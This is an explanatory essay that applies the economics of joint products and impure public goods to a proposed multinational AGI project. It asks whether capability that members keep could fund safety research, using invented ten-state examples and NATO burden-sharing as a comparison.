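# Joint-product models of an AGI project: can private capability pay for public safety?

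## What would an AGI project produce, and which outputs could be withheld?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that humans can do, and an AGI project is an organised effort to build it. Companies run today's projects, but researchers have also proposed one that several states would fund and oversee together. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a body in which member states invest. The body funds very large training runs, and members share the profit in proportion to their investment.

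A multinational AGI project would build powerful models and research how to keep them safe. Members could keep much of the capability for themselves, but work that lowers the chance of a catastrophe also lowers it for countries that never joined. Economists call two or more outputs of one activity joint products, and their standard example is cattle, which yield both meat and hides. The question for an AGI project is whether the capability that members keep could pay for the safety that everyone gets. Economists have studied the general question since the 1960s, and the theory is well established. No multinational AGI project exists to test it on, so its application here is mostly inference.

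### Public goods, club goods and easy riding

A good is excludable if someone can keep it from people who do not pay or do not belong to a group. It is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates rivalry with a grain of rice, which two people cannot both eat, and non-excludability with a streetlight, whose buyer cannot stop a neighbour from benefiting. A chatbot account is excludable because the provider can close it. An hour on a chip is rival because the chip cannot run someone else's job in the same hour.

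A private good, such as a block of chips reserved for one customer, is both excludable and rival. A public good is neither. A published method for detecting when a model is lying is close to a public good, because any laboratory can use it without using it up. A club good is excludable but not rival. The weights of a model (the numbers that store what it learned in training) fit this category, since ten member states could each hold a copy while the rest of the world holds none.

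Few goods are purely private or purely public. The economist James Buchanan pointed out in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that even a fire station protects the house next door better than the house across town. Later economists use "impure public good" for an activity or purchase that yields both a private and a public benefit. For example, a company that secures its data centre well protects its own trade secrets and makes it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model.

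Public goods are hard to fund. Suppose a safety programme costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two states. It is worth funding, since its total value is 200, and if the states split the cost, each gains 25. But if one state pays the whole cost, it loses 50 while the other gains 100. Each state does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and neither gains anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these numbers for two people and a radio station. Contributing nothing is called free riding. In easy riding, which is milder and probably more common, a state contributes something but less than the efficient amount, because it also benefits from what others contribute. Mengesha (2026) sees this pattern in AI already, where spending on the robustness of the wider AI ecosystem falls short because its benefits are diffuse and its costs are concentrated.

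### Olson's private inducements

Some large groups do fund things they share, despite this logic. American workers, farmers and doctors all had powerful lobbies, although any one of them could have benefited from the lobbying without paying. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argues that people joined these organisations for other reasons and that the lobby was a by-product. Farm organisations recruited through cooperatives and deducted their dues from the rebates that the cooperatives owed to farmers (Olson, 2008). Medical associations offered journals, referrals and insurance. Unions relied on compulsion, by making membership a condition of the job.

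Olson called these rewards and penalties "selective incentives" because they depend on whether a person has contributed to the collective good. He called a private good bundled with a collective good a "tied sale".

Two footnotes in *The Logic of Collective Action* set out when a tied sale can work. They matter more for an AGI project than the book's main text does. The private good must be worth more to the buyer than it costs to supply, by a margin larger than the dues. Suppose a cooperative spends 40 per farmer on insurance and its lobby needs 10 in dues from each. A farmer will join only if the insurance is worth more than 50 to them. The organisation also needs a surplus, which a seller in a perfectly competitive market doesn't have, because a rival will offer the same insurance for 40 without charging for a lobby. Olson's organisations therefore either had some market power or had two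 branches that helped each other, as when a lobby won tax breaks for the cooperative.

The same conditions apply to a project that provides model access instead of insurance and funds safety research instead of a lobby. Access must be worth more to a member state than the cost of providing it plus the charge for safety, and there must be no outside company selling equally good access without that charge.

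The analogy has two weaknesses. First, Olson meant the by-product theory for large groups. In a small group, a member's share of the common benefit can be big enough that it contributes without any inducement. Forethought's version has only nine founding states, so some of them might fund safety research unprompted. The large group, in Olson's sense, is everyone else. Second, a project's managers can spend a surplus on anything. Olson observed that members who stay for the private benefits will keep paying even when the leadership spends the money on aims they dislike. Managers could therefore fund more safety research than members would choose, but they could equally fund a bigger model.

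Versions of the tied sale already appear in writing on AI policy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews extra incentives for states to sign a safety treaty, including a joint research initiative that pools money and talent, and a certification scheme under which certified states restrict AI trade with uncertified ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers requiring AI companies to buy insurance through a mutual or a shared underwriting body. This would in effect make them join a joint venture in safety research, an arrangement closer to Olson's unions than to the cooperatives.

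In all of these cases, one branch of an organisation earns a surplus from the private output, and someone decides to spend it on another branch's public output. We can call this the budget channel. Joint production also offers an incentive channel, which needs no such decision. A farmer who raises more cattle for beef also produces more hides, whether or not anyone wants them. Similarly, if building a better model unavoidably produced safety knowledge, members who paid for capability would get safety along with it.

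How far that holds depends on how fixed the proportions are. In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, Buchanan discusses the shares that different users get from one public service. A town can train its police mainly to break up riots or mainly to catch safecrackers, and it can choose the mix within wide limits. The same reasoning applies to the mix of outputs from an AGI project, which could move staff and chips from safety to capability. Its proportions are probably much looser than those of a steer.

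### Sorting the outputs

The table uses the definitions to classify what an AGI project would plausibly make. These classifications are inferences, and several need the qualifications that follow.

| Output | Can the project keep outsiders from it? | Does one user leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Yes, by refusing service | Yes, while chips are scarce |
| Model weights | Yes, if security holds | No |
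| Revenue and equity | Yes | Yes |
| Military use | Yes | Partly, since an edge shrinks as more states share it |
| Safety knowledge | Yes, until someone publishes it | No |
| Safety tools | Partly | Mostly no, though expert staff are scarce |
| Lower risk of catastrophe | No | No |

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it takes scarce compute, so model access is not a pure club good. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research all draw on that pool. In a shared project, one member's heavy use would therefore leave less compute for other members, or for the safety research that access was supposed to fund.

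Revenue and equity are simple cases, since a dollar paid to one treasury cannot go to another. Military use is less simple because most of its value comes from excluding others, who miss the benefit and may one day have the advantage used against them.

Some of the gains from capability would reach outsiders even if the project tried to withhold them. If its models discovered that an old, cheap drug works against a second disease, patients everywhere would gain. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) treats large language models themselves as quasi-public goods. A project might also choose to share access. Under Forethought's proposal, non-members that agree to stop training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access. Copying and theft also make exclusion harder, since a state that steals the weights, or trains its own model on the project's outputs, gets much of the capability without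 paying.

### Safety is three outputs

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, identifies public goods at three levels within AI safety, which people often describe simply as a global public good. The technical level covers the safety and reliability of AI systems, along with testing frameworks and evaluation tools. The knowledge level consists of scientific understanding. The institutional level covers governance frameworks, such as procedures for responding to incidents. The paper also distinguishes the core good, a world with safe and controllable AI, from the tools that help bring it about. The core good can be fully public even if states keep the tools to themselves for advantage.

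For working out who would pay, it helps to regroup these into knowledge, tools and lower risk.

Safety knowledge is what a project learns about making models behave, such as why a training method produces deception or how to read a model's internal workings. It is never rival, but whether outsiders can have it depends on whether the project shares it. Blomquist and colleagues expect such knowledge to spread eventually, even where patents or secrecy slow it down, citing the field's habit of posting papers and code openly. That habit developed among academics and companies, however, and a project with state-grade security might not follow it.

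Tools include test suites, monitoring software and written procedures. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls a well-designed frontier benchmark non-excludable and non-rival "once used as a public standard", but until then the owner can withhold it. It also argues that benchmarks become more expensive as models improve, because someone must keep writing harder questions, while whoever pays captures only a fraction of the benefit. Using the tools also takes skilled people, and a team that is testing one country's model is not testing another's. Blomquist and colleagues therefore describe the expertise as rival and, for a time, excludable.

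Everyone benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe. If an AI system escapes human control, the damage will not be confined to the states that built it, and a state that spent nothing on prevention is protected as much as the state that paid for most of it. This part of safety fits the textbook definition of a public good. Members have less selfish reason to fund it than any other part, though a very large state might still find some of it worth buying alone.

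However, a project cannot produce the lower risk by itself. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016) divides the problem into parts that are different kinds of global public good. In Blomquist and colleagues' terms, a basic discovery in safety is a "single best-shot" good, since one success can serve the whole world. Preventing unsafe development is a "weakest link" good, since one careless developer can endanger everybody. A project could therefore make its own models perfectly safe and still leave the world exposed to someone else's. Outsiders would have to learn and use its methods to achieve the full reduction in risk.

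Customers will pay for some safety work, because a model that makes fewer costly mistakes is a better product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a formal model in which firms that adopt a language model cut their production costs but bear the cost of safety accidents, so the provider's safety spending affects what it can charge. A state that joined an AGI project to gain capability would want this kind of safety anyway, but it would have much less reason to want protection for third countries.

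### Why states might keep safety findings secret

Releasing a safety finding can also help others build more capable models. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox" in which safety measures often need advanced capabilities to work, and progress on safety can make models more powerful. For example, a better understanding of what happens inside a model (interpretability) might improve oversight but also help someone build a stronger and riskier system. A state that fears its rivals may decide that this risk outweighs the benefit to oversight and publish nothing.

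They do think that much safety work can be separated from capability, such as tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident procedures, audit tools, shutdown mechanisms, and access controls. They consider technical alignment research (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend), reliability improvements, and "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that people cannot easily check) to be entangled with capability.

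The lists of separable and entangled work overlap. Evaluation frameworks appear on both, with those that need sophisticated AI reasoning listed as entangled. Interpretability is the main example of entangled work, but it also appears among the work a state could credibly separate. This overlap is a minor flaw in a paper meant to open a research agenda. But if a treaty required members to "publish safety research and protect capability research", someone would have to decide which category each finding belonged to. People also disagree about whether more capable AI is more dangerous on balance.

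A more hopeful view came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, where more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes, worked on shared priorities for safety research. The resulting document argues that some safety advances benefit everyone and give minimal competitive advantage, and compares them to the safety information that rivals Boeing and Airbus exchange. Its candidates include certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. The argument does not cover sensitive intellectual property.

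This seems right, and it removes one motive for secrecy, but it doesn't help with funding and may even show where funding is hardest to get. A state loses little by sharing a test that gives it no advantage, but for the same reason it has little private motive to pay for one. Findings with a large private payoff will attract money without any special arrangement, but states would rather hide them. An AGI project would therefore depend most on its private output to fund the work that is shareable but unprofitable.

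### Publication as a choice

Whether a good is excludable depends partly on law and technology. Radio was a public good when anyone with a receiver could tune in, but encryption now lets broadcasters exclude people. Cars are private goods because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion that government provision can itself make a good public, since nobody then bothers to invent a way to exclude people who don't pay. A state-run AGI project would be an exception, because rivalry between governments would give them a strong reason to develop ways to keep its outputs from each other.

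Of the "public safety" that a project would supply, only the lower risk is public by nature. The knowledge and most of the tools are public if the project's rules make them so. A government can also impose such a rule. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that every company deploying a frontier model also release a small open model derived from it, so that independent researchers can study the small model and develop safety methods for the large one. According to the proposal, this would take the company one extra run of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The proposal is worth much less wherever findings from the small model don't carry over to the large one.

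Publishing safety knowledge removes one reason for states to join the project. While the knowledge is secret, it is a club good, and a state that wanted it would have to join and pay. Economists who study coalitions would call it a membership benefit, because a state gets it only while it belongs. But secrecy also withholds safety methods from the outside developers most likely to cause an accident, which would harm members along with everyone else. A project would have to weigh these two effects, probably differently for different findings. One plausible compromise is to publish methods and tests but sell expert help in applying them, since expertise is the scarce part.

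### Formal models so far

Searches of preprints and the wider web in early December 2026 found no published formal joint-product model of an AGI project, though they may have missed one. They found related models, and two of the closest are by the economist Li Gan.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the danger. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the stakes of all of them, so each company gains the full benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the hazard it adds. In the illustrative calibration, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. These figures rest on assumed risks and are not forecasts. The model includes a private output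 and a public harm, but no joint body to which anyone contributes and no choice about how much safety research to fund.

One of its results is that if every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, each would bear the whole hazard of its own research, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan notes that real open releases fall well short of this. Still, the result is awkward for a project that plans to pay for safety by selling exclusive capability, because the exclusivity that buyers pay for also makes rivals race.

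Gan's other paper, on allocating compute, is closer to the budget question. In its model, a single company divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research, and a regulator decides whether customers, capability research or both should give up chips for extra safety work. Once the frontier is finished, capability research no longer needs its share. If customers will then receive more than about 63.5 percent of all compute, they benefit greatly from finishing early, so taking chips from them sacrifices less value than taking them from capability research. Below that threshold, capability research should give up chips as well. In the baseline scenario, taking chips from customers for early safety work reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent.

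That is a numerical example of a private output paying for a public one. But the regulator in Gan can order it, whereas each member state of an AGI project would decide how much to contribute, knowing that the others were doing the same. A model of the project has to begin from that decision.

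## How does a second, private output change what each state contributes?

Cornes and Sandler built the standard model of this kind of decision in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (1984). In their model, a consumer buys one product and gets both a private and a shared benefit from it. Here the consumer is a state, the private benefit is capability, and the shared benefit is safety.

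### One purchase, two benefits

In the model, a state's wellbeing depends on three quantities:

U = u(c, x, Z)

A state is better off with more of any of three things. The first, c, is everything the state could spend money on besides the AGI project, such as hospitals and roads. The second, x, is the capability it gets for itself. The third, Z, is the total amount of safety, including the safety that other states produce.

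The state buys units of a joint activity, q, at a price of p each, and every unit yields β units of capability and γ units of safety. In an AGI project, a unit of q might be one month of a shared training and research programme. Because the state can't buy x or Z directly, and β and γ are fixed, it can't get more capability without also getting more safety.

The state splits its budget, I, between the joint activity and everything else, so c + pq = I. It takes the safety that the other states produce, Z̃, as given, so total safety is Z = Z̃ + γq.

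Now suppose the state considers buying one more unit of q. It would give up p of other spending, and it would gain β units of capability and γ units of safety. It keeps buying until the cost of another unit equals the gain:

p = β × (marginal value of x) + γ × (marginal value of Z)

"Marginal value" here means the amount of other spending the state would give up for one more unit. Suppose each unit of q costs 10 and yields two units of capability and one of safety. A state that values one more unit of capability at 4 and one more of safety at 2 has reached its stopping point, because 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10. (The rule can be derived by substituting the constraints into u, differentiating with respect to q, setting the result to zero and dividing by the marginal utility of c.)

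If β is zero, the capability term disappears and q is a pure public good, so the state buys only as much as its own benefit from safety justifies. In the example, that benefit is 2 and the price is 10, so the state would stop buying much earlier. When β is positive, the benefit from capability covers most of the price.

For the group as a whole, the efficient amount follows a slightly different rule:

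p = β × (marginal value of x) + γ × (marginal value of Z, added up over all states)

The capability term is the same in both rules, which differ only because the buyer leaves out the value of safety to other states. A private output therefore gives each state a reason to buy more, but no reason to count the benefit to the others.

### Ten states with invented numbers

A small example shows how much this matters. The numbers are invented and don't describe real AI programmes, and I is large enough never to bind. Cornes and Sandler use a constant price and let the value of each output decline, but to keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a rising cost and constant values.

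Suppose ten identical states each choose a contribution q. Each unit contributed yields one unit of capability, worth b to the state that makes it, and one unit of safety, worth v to every state. Contributing q costs q²/2, so the marginal cost is q. Each state therefore chooses q = b + v. The efficient contribution, which counts the safety benefit to all ten states, is b + 10v.

With v = 1, the results for three values of b are as follows.

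| Value of capability (b) | Level each state chooses | Efficient level | Chosen ÷ efficient | Total safety | Loss per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 40.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 19 | 0.53 | 100 | 40.5 |
| 90 | 91 | 100 | 0.91 | 910 | 40.5 |

The fourth column is Cornes and Sandler's index of easy riding, which is the level states choose divided by the efficient level. It lies between 0 and 1, and lower values mean more easy riding. The last column is the net benefit each state would gain if all ten moved to the efficient level.

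In this example, private benefits from capability lead states to produce more safety. Total safety rises from 10 to 100 when capability is worth 9 per unit instead of nothing, even though no state has become more generous.

However, each state still stops 9 units below the efficient level in every row, because a unit of safety is worth 9 to the other nine states together. The index rises to 0.91 only because both levels grow while the gap between them stays the same. Cornes and Sandler warn against reading the index as a measure of welfare. Their warning applies here, because each state loses 40.5 (last column) whether the index is 0.10 or 0.91.

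The loss is constant, but it falls from 81 percent of the benefit the states could have had at b = 0 to less than 1 percent at b = 90. If the stakes are mostly commercial, the problem is nearly solved at b = 90. But the size of the loss relative to the capability programme doesn't matter if the missing 90 units of safety include the work that would have prevented a catastrophe. The example can't settle which case applies because it gives every unit of safety the same value.

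### When one state's effort encourages another's

So far, each state in the example makes the same choice whatever the others do. Its reaction curve, which shows how much it contributes at each level of the others' contributions, is therefore flat. For a pure public good the curve usually slopes downwards, because a state that gets more safety from its neighbours has less need to pay for its own. Cornes and Sandler show that if income has no effect on the demand for safety, an extra unit from one state leads another to cut back by a unit, so the total does not change.

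A joint product can make the curve slope upwards. This depends mainly on whether the two outputs are complements in consumption, meaning that having more of one raises what a state would pay for the other. Cornes and Sandler borrow a test from the economist John Hicks. In it, a state gets more safety while its capability stays constant, and loses enough other spending to leave it no better off overall. The two outputs are complements if the state would then pay more for capability than before, and substitutes if it would pay less.

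For AI, capability and safety could be complements or substitutes. A government might want to run its hospitals and tax offices on advanced models. An accident anywhere might turn the public against the technology, so the models are a better investment in a safer world, and the two are complements. If a government instead wants powerful AI as protection against other people's dangerous AI, a safer world makes capability less valuable, and the two are substitutes. A single government could have both motives, and neither case is based on data.

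Even when the outputs are complements, the reaction curve may not slope upwards. More safety from others makes capability more valuable, which encourages a state to buy more q, but it also makes further safety less valuable, which discourages the state from buying more. Leaving income aside, the curve slopes upwards only if the first effect, weighted by β, is larger than the second, weighted by γ. If the outputs are complements, states are therefore more likely to raise their contributions in response to each other's when the project yields a lot of capability and a little safety per unit.

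Income effects can also raise a state's contribution. When other states supply more safety, a state is better off without having spent anything, and it may use some of the gain to buy more capability. Since capability comes only through q, it then produces more safety too. Cornes and Sandler (1994), in *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model*, stress that upward-sloping curves can appear even without income effects, which can't happen with a pure public good. Sandler and the economist James Murdoch tested the idea on the military spending of NATO members.

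### Why encouragement can widen the gap

We can add complementarity to the ten-state example by giving each state an extra benefit of k × x × Z. Let k = 0.02 and keep b = 9 and v = 1. If total safety is 100, a unit of capability is now worth 11 to its owner instead of 9.

A state that adds a unit of q still gets b + v, which is 10. It also gets kZ, because the new unit of capability is worth more in a safer world, and kx, because the new unit of safety makes all of its existing capability more valuable. With ten identical states, x equals q and Z equals 10q, so these two terms add up to 0.22q. Each state stops where q = 10 + 0.22q, which gives q = 12.8.

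An additional unit of safety raises the value of capability in all ten states, so the efficient level for the group satisfies q = 19 + 0.4q, which gives q ≈ 31.7.

| Strength of complementarity (k) | Level each state chooses | Efficient level | Chosen ÷ efficient | Shortfall per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 19 | 0.53 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 12.8 | 31.7 | 0.40 | 18.8 |
| 0.04 | 17.9 | 95 | 0.19 | 77.1 |

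Complementarity raises what every state contributes, but the efficient level rises faster. This is because one state's safety work now makes its neighbours' capability more useful as well as protecting them, and the state doing the work ignores both benefits. At k = 0.02, each state's net benefit is about 194, up from 140 without complementarity. The best they could do is about 301, and they fall further short of the best than they did without complementarity.

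The encouragement is weak in this example. If one state adds ten units, each of the others adds only about 0.2 of a unit. If the encouragement were too strong, contributions would keep escalating and never settle. For a group of ten, Cornes and Sandler's stability condition requires each state to respond to one extra unit from a single neighbour with less than one ninth of a unit. Even before responses reach that threshold, the efficient level given by the formula grows without limit as k approaches 0.05, so the last row of the table is better read as showing direction than as a plausible case.

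Whether complementarity widens the gap depends on how quickly the value of each output declines, and here the values of the basic benefits don't decline at all. But an upward-sloping reaction curve in real states' spending would not be evidence that those states were close to the efficient level.

### Larger groups

Olson's work led economists to expect easy riding to get worse as a group grows. Each member's contribution helps more people, so the efficient level rises, while the member's own reason to contribute stays the same. In the ten-state example with b = 9 and k = 0, the index would fall from 0.91 for two states to 0.53 for ten and 0.34 for twenty.

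Cornes and Sandler call their conclusion on group size "agnostic". They distinguish two senses of free riding in a large group. In the absolute sense, each member's contribution shrinks towards zero as the group grows. In the relative sense, it shrinks towards zero as a share of the efficient contribution. With joint products, neither has to happen. The private output keeps each member contributing, which prevents free riding in the absolute sense. In the example, each state still chooses 10 however many states there are.

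An upward-sloping reaction curve makes members contribute more as the group grows, but it doesn't guarantee a rise in the index, which measures their contributions relative to the efficient level. Cornes and Sandler draw a case with groups of two, three and four members in which the index does rise with each new member, because members contribute more while the efficient contribution per member falls. The index would also rise if the efficient contribution grew more slowly than the chosen one. With k = 0.02, going from ten states to twenty makes each state in the example contribute more, but the index drops from 0.40 to 0.12 because the efficient level grows much faster.

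If additional safety were worth nothing beyond some level, the efficient contribution per member would eventually fall as the group grew. Cornes and Sandler think this case is particularly important. Suppose that, in the example with b = 9 and k = 0, the first 100 units of total safety are worth 1 each to every state and any further units are worth nothing. The index is still 0.91 for a group of two and 0.67 for a group of six. It then rises, because more states are dividing the same 100 units among themselves. It reaches 0.80 for eight states and 1 for ten, which each choose 10 units and together supply the 100 they need.

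This is also the case in which private benefits close the gap. If capability were worth nothing, ten states would each supply 1 unit towards the same target of 100, giving an index of 0.10. With capability worth 9, they reach the target even though each state considers only its own benefit.

Safety from AI catastrophe has a kind of ceiling, because a probability can't fall below zero, but it's hard to know how much work reaching it would take. If that work is small compared with the safety an AGI project would produce anyway, spending on capability could fund nearly all of it. If it is much larger, the project would be in the earlier part of the example, where more capability spending leaves the shortfall unchanged. People who disagree about how hard alignment is will disagree about which case applies, and the model can't resolve that disagreement.

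### What the states expect of each other

The results above assume that each state takes the others' contributions as fixed. Cornes and Sandler admit that this is hard to justify for a group of two and easier to accept for a large one. An AGI project of nine or ten governments in constant contact seems closer to the group of two.

An alternative, called "Kantian" behaviour, is for each member to assume that the rest will act as it does. In the basic example, a state that expected nine others to match it would choose 19 units, the efficient level. Governments are unlikely to form that belief through philosophical argument, but they might form it under a treaty that made each member's contribution depend on the others'. Somebody would have to check that every member had contributed.

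Transfers between states are another possibility. In *The private provision of international impure public goods*, a study of climate policy, Altemeyer-Bartscher and Rübbelke assume that countries will undersupply an impure public good and must negotiate voluntarily to provide more. They examine a scheme meant to raise each country's contribution to the efficient level, and ask how private benefits affect it. Countries still have to negotiate, and the private benefits are part of the problem their negotiators face.

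Even identical states might contribute different amounts. If their reaction curves slope downwards steeply enough, an equal split is unstable, and a small disturbance pushes the group towards an outcome in which one state contributes most of the total. Each state is responding sensibly, contributing less the more it expects from its partners. Which state becomes the main contributor depends on how much each was contributing at the start. A country that began an AGI project with a large national programme could therefore end up paying most of the bill, even if its partners were equally rich and equally worried.

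A private output also changes what happens when money moves from one member to another. Cornes and Sandler discuss Peter Warr's result that redistributing income among contributors to a purely public good leaves its total supply unchanged, because those who gain income give more and those who lose it give less by the same amount. With a private output attached, these changes generally don't cancel out. It would then matter for safety whether the project's budget came from states keen on capability or states indifferent to it.

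Pure and impure public goods are less distinct than this contrast suggests. In *The purity of impure public goods*, Brumme, Buchholz and Rübbelke (2023) show how to transform the impure model into a pure one, though only for some kinds of preferences, and use the conversion to explain why income transfers matter in the impure case. In the 2021 working-paper version, people in the converted model can reach a point where they want no more private consumption.

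### Changing the proportions

Cornes and Sandler's 1984 model takes β and γ as given. An AGI project could change both, and technical progress would too. In their 1994 paper, Cornes and Sandler work out how a consumer responds to changes in the proportions, price, income and the contributions of others.

Kotchen's *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption* (2003) reworks these results for "green" products such as shade-grown coffee, which provides coffee to the drinker and some protected forest to everyone. The relevant case is where the joint product is the only source of either benefit. If each unit yields more of the public benefit, the total public benefit rises when the two benefits are substitutes, but could rise or fall when they are complements. If each unit yields more of the private benefit, the total public benefit could rise or fall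 whether the two are substitutes or complements.

The second result arises because a better private return makes each unit of q more attractive but also lets a state get the same capability from fewer units. In the ten-state example with b = 9, where states always want more capability, doubling the capability from each unit of q would raise each state's choice from 10 to 19. Now suppose no state can use more than 10 units of capability. Before the improvement, each state chooses 10 units of q. Afterwards it chooses 5, because these give it all the capability it can use and a further unit would cost 5 and bring only 1 in safety. Total safety from the ten states falls from 100 to 50.

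Cheaper capability could therefore reduce the safety produced alongside it. This may be a minor risk for an AGI project, because states competing for military advantage will probably always want more capability. The risk would be more serious if the project's members wanted specific things, such as better medical research or a modern tax system.

A project might also deliberately shift its mix towards safety. Suppose each unit of q yields two units of output in total, which the project can divide as it likes, with b = 9 and v = 1 as before. A state then chooses q = 9β + γ.

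| Capability per unit (β) | Safety per unit (γ) | Level each state chooses | Safety from each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 14 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A project devoted to safety alone produces less safety than one that splits its effort evenly, because the states contribute less to it. The even split is also close to the best option, which yields 10.1 units per state at a slightly higher share of safety. These results hold only while contributions are voluntary. If the ten states could bind themselves to the efficient level, they would put everything into safety, which is worth 10 to the group, compared with 9 for capability. Each state would choose 20 units of q and supply 40 units of safety. Advocates of pure safety projects and of joint projects may therefore agree about the value of safety and disagree only about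 whether governments would keep such a commitment.

Real states can also pay for safety separately, for example through a national research institute, which makes their response harder to predict. Chan and Kotchen (2012), in *A Generalized Impure Public Good and Linear Characteristics Model of Green Consumption*, study shoppers who can buy organic food, give directly to an environmental cause, or do both. If organic food becomes more nutritious, a shopper may buy less of it, get the same nutrition and give the savings to the cause, so the environment gains. The finding that demand can fall in this way corrects Kotchen's earlier work. But if organic farming becomes cleaner, a shopper may buy more organic food and cut the donation so much that the environment loses overall. This happens when the shopper sees nutrition and environmental quality as substitutes.

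The equivalent for an AGI project would be a government that joined, saw that the project's models came with good safety research, and closed part of its own safety institute. Anyone who judged the project by its own safety research would then overestimate how much it had added to the total.

### Incentive channel and budget channel

All of these examples except the last rely on the incentive channel, which works only as long as γ holds. If the project's managers could quietly move researchers from safety to capability, states would keep contributing, perhaps more than before, but the project would produce less safety.

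The budget channel needs a fund that someone decides to spend on safety. Cornes and Sandler's model has no such fund, but we can add one to the ten-state example.

In the earlier example, with b = 9, v = 1 and one unit of each output per unit of q, each state chooses 10 units, and total safety is 100. If some safety work produces no capability and costs 5 per unit, no state would buy it alone, because a unit is worth only 1 to each state, although it is worth 10 to the group. The project could raise the money for this work in two ways.

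It could charge 2 for every unit of q. Each state would then cut its choice from 10 to 8, and total safety from the joint activity would fall from 100 to 80. The charge would raise 160, enough to buy 32 units of safety-only work and bring the total to 112. But 20 of those 32 units would only replace the safety lost because of the charge. If safety-only work cost more than 8 per unit, the charge would reduce total safety.

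The project could instead charge every member a flat fee of 16. The fee doesn't depend on q, so each state still chooses 10 units. The project raises the same 160 and buys the same 32 units, but total safety is now 132. Each state pays 16 and gets 32 in return.

The flat membership fee is clearly better in this example because a charge on the joint activity discourages it, so the budget channel offsets part of the gain from the incentive channel. This also holds more widely. But a flat fee is harder to collect, because each state would prefer the other nine to pay and the project can only enforce payment by withholding capability from a state that refuses. Capability is worth 90 to each state here and costs it 50, which leaves a surplus of 40 to pay the fee. The project could not draw on that surplus if a state could get equally good models elsewhere.

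The flat-fee result also assumes that states don't react to the extra safety. If they value safety less as they get more of it, they may do less themselves when the fund buys more. Kotchen finds that people offset only part of what an outside source adds when the joint product is the only source of both benefits and the two are substitutes. When people also give directly to the public cause, and income has no effect on how much of the public benefit they want, they cut their donations by exactly what the outside source adds. A project that wanted its safety fund to come on top of national safety budgets would probably have to make those budgets a condition of membership.

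## What do defence alliances show?

Governments have shared the cost of defence for centuries, and their military budgets are the main real-world test of the joint-product model. Most of the research is on the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949. Its members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

In the mid-1960s the United States contributed far more to NATO than its allies did, although the Soviet Union threatened them more. Zeckhauser recalls in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that he and Olson began studying this puzzle at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in the summer of 1965.

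### Defence as a pure public good

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treats NATO's defence as a pure public good for its members. Suppose a large country would buy 10 units of defence on its own, and a small one would buy 4. Once they are allies, the small country gets the benefit of the large one's 10 units, so it buys none, while the large country still buys 10. The outcome is less lopsided if the small country spends some of its savings on more defence, but the large country's share of the cost is still greater than its share of the benefit.

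If this is right, allies with bigger economies should spend a bigger percentage of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this with 1964 data for 14 allies. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest economy, spent 1.7 percent. The rank correlation between economic size and defence burden was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. In 1960 it was 0.635. Differences in income per person did not explain the pattern.

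Portugal fits the pattern badly. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but the second-highest burden, at 7.7 percent, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. NATO had no stake in that war, although the extra troops may have strengthened the alliance too. This one country's strong private motive hid much of the pattern in the 1964 data, where the correlation rises from 0.49 to about 0.73 when Portugal is left out.

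Olson and Zeckhauser recognised that private benefits weaken their prediction. They concluded that allies that distrust each other may coordinate badly but field larger forces, because each wants some of its army for its own purposes.

### Shared deterrence and private defence

Cornes and Sandler apply their joint-product model to the same alliance. American nuclear weapons could protect a new ally without protecting the old ones any less, because the threat of retaliation was just as frightening. It was also hard to exclude an ally from this protection, because an attack on it could kill other members' troops or spread fallout over their territory. Conventional forces differ on both counts, since a division guarding one stretch of border can't guard another at the same time, and the country that owns it can withdraw it.

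On this account, the pure public model worked well in the 1960s because NATO had weak conventional forces and relied on nuclear deterrence. Its doctrine of massive retaliation left an American president few choices between doing nothing and starting a nuclear war. Under the later doctrine of flexible response, NATO would meet an attack with graduated measures, and the first fighting would probably be conventional and on European soil. European governments could no longer leave their security to the American arsenal, so their own conventional forces became more valuable to them. Conventional and nuclear forces also became complements, since both were now part of the same sequence of responses.

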